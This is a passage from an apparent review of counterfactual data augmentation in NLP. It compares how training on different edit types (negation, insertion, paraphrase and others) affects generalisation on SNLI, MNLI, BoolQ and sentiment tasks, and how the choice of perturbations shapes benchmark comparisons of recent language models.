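| Quantifier | 74.4 | 69.9 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
| Negation | 69.3 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 66.8 |
| Deletion | 65.8 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

The model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on the insertion test but only 55.0% on the negation test, below the 69.3% scored by the model trained on unedited data. It beat that model on deletions, which makes sense because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. Training on resemantic edits, which replace phrases, transferred best, probably because such edits cover many kinds of change.

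Part of this pattern depends on which examples Joshi and He used. When they repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data, training on lexical or resemantic edits was better on average than training on unedited data for all six types. Training on insertions was still worse than training on unedited data for four types, most of all for negation (57.8%, compared with 66.8%). The evidence that training on a narrow set of edits makes a model worse is therefore good for insertions but weak for lexical and resemantic edits.

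The harm also mostly disappeared when edits made up a small part of the training data. With 7,000 examples, only a tenth of them edits, the model trained with insertions and the one trained without edits both scored 77.3% on negation. The ordinary examples apparently kept the model from ignoring everything that the edits left unchanged. The BoolQ experiment also used a small share of edits, 683 among 9,427 examples, and adding them improved accuracy in 13 of 15 comparisons. In the other two, a model trained on negations did slightly worse on lexical and resemantic edits.

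### More types compared with more edits

Joshi and He then kept the training set at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types, starting with insertions alone. The models' accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types.

This result supports collecting varied edits, but insertion was also the worst type to train on alone. Some of the gain may have come from having fewer insertions, regardless of which types replaced them. Repeating the experiment with the types in a different order would help test this explanation.

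Collecting more edits of the same kinds worked less well. Models trained on SNLI edits did better on MNLI than models trained on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples, but worse when there were more. RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MNLI after training on the edited dataset and 73.8% after training on ordinary data. BERT, which was pretrained on less text, scored about the same with both (60.2% and 59.7%). Joshi and He suggest that stronger models can already learn most of the information in the edits from ordinary examples.

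### Negation and contradiction

Although negations were rare among the SNLI edits, the edited dataset strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Most hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" were already contradictions in the original sample, and including the edits raised that share. Kaushik and colleagues list "no" among the ten words that workers inserted most often when they turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction.

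Joshi and He measured the effect on models with two tests. One adds the phrase "and false is not true" to MNLI hypotheses, which introduces a "not" without changing the label. The other uses ordinary MNLI pairs in which the hypothesis contains a negation but the label isn't "contradiction".

| Training data | Added phrase | Negation without contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 57.5% | 63.3% |
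| SNLI with edits | 49.6% | 55.7% |

Adding more negations of the same kind could make this worse. The dataset would also need negations that lead to the other labels, such as ones that turn a contradiction into an entailment. Counting edits by type alone wouldn't reveal the problem, so a coverage table should also record the label before and after each edit.

The edits strengthened another known artifact in the same way. A hypothesis that shares more than 90% of its words with the premise is usually labeled entailment, and this pattern was more common in the edited dataset.

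### Repeated wording as another explanation

Counterfactual datasets may give disappointing results for reasons other than a lack of variety in edit types. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared three training sets: 1,700 SNLI originals with their edits (8,300 pairs in total), 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. On MNLI, models trained on the originals and edits did no better than models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, but they did better than models trained on the originals alone.

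Huang and colleagues suggest that edits help because they add some new wording, and that ordinary examples help as much or more because they add more of it. A minimal edit repeats most of a sentence, so it adds few new phrases. The originals alone contained 21,500 different four-word sequences, the dataset with edits contained 42,500, and the ordinary data contained 60,200.

Both explanations could be right. New edit types usually add new words, so Joshi and He's experiment on the number of types doesn't distinguish between the explanations. A better test would vary the number of types while keeping the number of distinct phrases the same.

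A lack of new phrases is a weaker explanation for the negation problem. Huang and colleagues found that the model trained with edits did worse on the test with "and false is not true" than the one trained on only the 1,700 originals, even though the edits had increased the variety of wording. They still recommend such edits for test sets, where the aim is to find gaps rather than to teach a model the whole task.

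*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) addressed the repeated wording with a program that makes larger edits to film reviews while keeping them similar to the originals. Training on its output sometimes worked better for sentiment classification than training on human-written edits. But larger edits are less useful for testing, because they don't isolate what the model missed.

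### Where edited training data helped

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to classify sentiment using 3,400 film reviews, either all unedited or half edited. The model trained on the half-edited set did better on text from other sources.

| Test | Ordinary reviews | Half edited |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

One plausible reason is that sentiment depends heavily on words of opinion, which people change to flip a review's label. In terms of the linear model, these edits may cover more than half of the robust signal. In natural language inference, almost any word can decide the label, so a few kinds of edit leave much more of that signal uncovered.

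On BoolQ, the benefit of training on edited questions depends on what they cost. When the training sets were the same size, Khashabi and colleagues found little difference between edited and independently written questions on two of three tests. But their edited questions cost 20 cents each, and they estimate that new ones would cost about 60 cents. For the same money, edited questions would give better results, by about 10% on the expert-written BoolQ contrast sets and 5% on a different set of yes/no questions. This benefit disappears if edits cost as much as new examples, and Joshi and He cite a study that found the two about equally expensive.

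Khashabi and colleagues' full results also fit the argument about coverage. A RoBERTa model trained only on the edited BoolQ dataset scored 78.4% on new questions from the same process but 69.3% on the experts' edits. A model trained on ordinary BoolQ questions scored 71.1% on the experts' edits. Training on both datasets raised the score on those edits to 76.4%, although that model had about twice as much training data.

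### Leaving out one type at a time

*Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* provides the strongest evidence that models can transfer what they learn between edit types. The researchers used Polyjuice to generate edits of film-review sentences in all eight types. People labeled 100 of the 1,000 training edits. A program labeled the other 900 by comparing each edited sentence with its original and the original's label to decide whether the sentiment had changed. The researchers then trained the final sentiment classifier on all 1,000 edits.

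The transfer test left out one edit type at a time. The table shows the final classifier's error rate, in percent, on each omitted type.

| Type left out | No edits in training | Left out of both programs' training | Left out of the labeling program only | Nothing left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 19.1 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Quantifier | 18.1 | 13.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Lexical | 21.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
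| Resemantic | 20.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Insertion | 17.5 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Deletion | 21.0 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Restructure | 18.3 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Shuffle | 17.4 | 9.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Leaving an edit type out of the labeling program's training did almost no harm. For example, the program could label negations about as usefully when it was trained without any labeled ones, so people may not need to label every type. But the final classifier was still trained on edits of the missing type, with the program's labels.

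The column where both programs missed a type is closer to Joshi and He's question. Error rates there were about two and a half to nine times as high as with nothing left out, but still well below those without any edits. Training on seven types therefore helped with the eighth, which is more encouraging than Joshi and He's results from training on one. Insertion and deletion had the lowest error rates when left out, probably because each is the reverse of the other.

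These results may not carry over to inference. Sentiment has only two labels here, and the same generator produced the training and test edits. Some labels are also doubtful. In the paper's example, "A dog is embraced by the dog" is labeled positive and the version with "not" is labeled negative, although neither sentence expresses an opinion. A classifier could do well on such examples by learning to associate "not" with the negative label.

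### The choice of edits in current benchmarks

The mix of edit types also affects comparisons between more recent models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied four groups of label-preserving edits to popular benchmarks. They changed words by adding typos or spaces, padded prompts with characters such as quotation marks or line breaks, added context such as a persona, and paraphrased questions. A language model and three human annotators checked samples of the edits and found that 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer.

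The table shows how many percentage points four of the eight models lost. Each figure is the largest drop from any edit in the group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

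A test with only paraphrases would make Qwen3-8B look far more stable than GPT-5, while a test with only padding would lead to the opposite conclusion. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, so its losses may be larger than in normal use, but the reversal still shows how much the choice of edits can matter. An average across the groups would also depend on each group's weight, just as the SNLI score depended on the share of negations.

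Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open models before and after each edit. A single edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases, but that figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, so the correlation between the two rankings is more informative. When the prompt contained no worked examples, adding spaces around punctuation or splitting words changed the ranking little, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. For comparison, one swap between neighbors in a ranking of six lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking much more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67.

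Some evidence also suggests that no edit type is generally harder than the others. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that formatting choices, such as replacing spaces with tabs, had only a minor effect on performance. It also cites a benchmark of questions about tables in which no type of edit was consistently the hardest. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the reversal between GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B. If different models are sensitive to different edits, the choice of edit types can affect a comparison between two models even when no type is hardest overall.

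Even edits with the same name can lead to different conclusions. Kostić and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms lowered Llama 3.3-70B's MMLU score by 9.3 points. In Romanou and colleagues' Brittlebench experiments, which include MMLU, paraphrases lowered the same model's scores by less than one point on average, although one of the three kinds of paraphrase also changed the words. A likely reason is that Kostić and colleagues rewrote the answer options as well as the questions, sometimes replacing technical terms, while Romanou and colleagues paraphrased only the questions. The benchmarks and the models that wrote the paraphrases also differed.

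A shared set of definitions would remove some of these differences. *perturber* (2026) describes software with 68 edits in 11 families, so that different studies can apply exactly the same edit. The software and the Brittlebench experiments cover only edits that preserve meaning, so neither can test whether a model misses a change in meaning.

Standard definitions also don't determine which edits belong in a test. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this choice is part of the theory behind a score. They write a model's result on question i as

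φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the model's ability on the question, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the particular wording, and εᵢ is random error. Averaging over many wordings recovers θᵢ only if the effects of wording cancel out across the ways people would naturally ask the question. Nobody knows that distribution, so every set of edits is an assumption about it. A test made mostly of typos assumes that users mostly make typos.

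Label-flipping edits need a further assumption because they change the question, not just its wording. A single score for "two", "three" and "not" treats counting and negation as parts of one ability, weighted by how many edits of each type the test contains. Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators publish a card with each result, stating what a higher score means, which abilities the questions require and which kinds of variation the test includes. They also recommend checking whether the conclusions hold under other plausible assumptions. For the SNLI edits, evaluators could weight all six types equally, which would lower the imaginary model's overall score from 93.7% to 87.5%.
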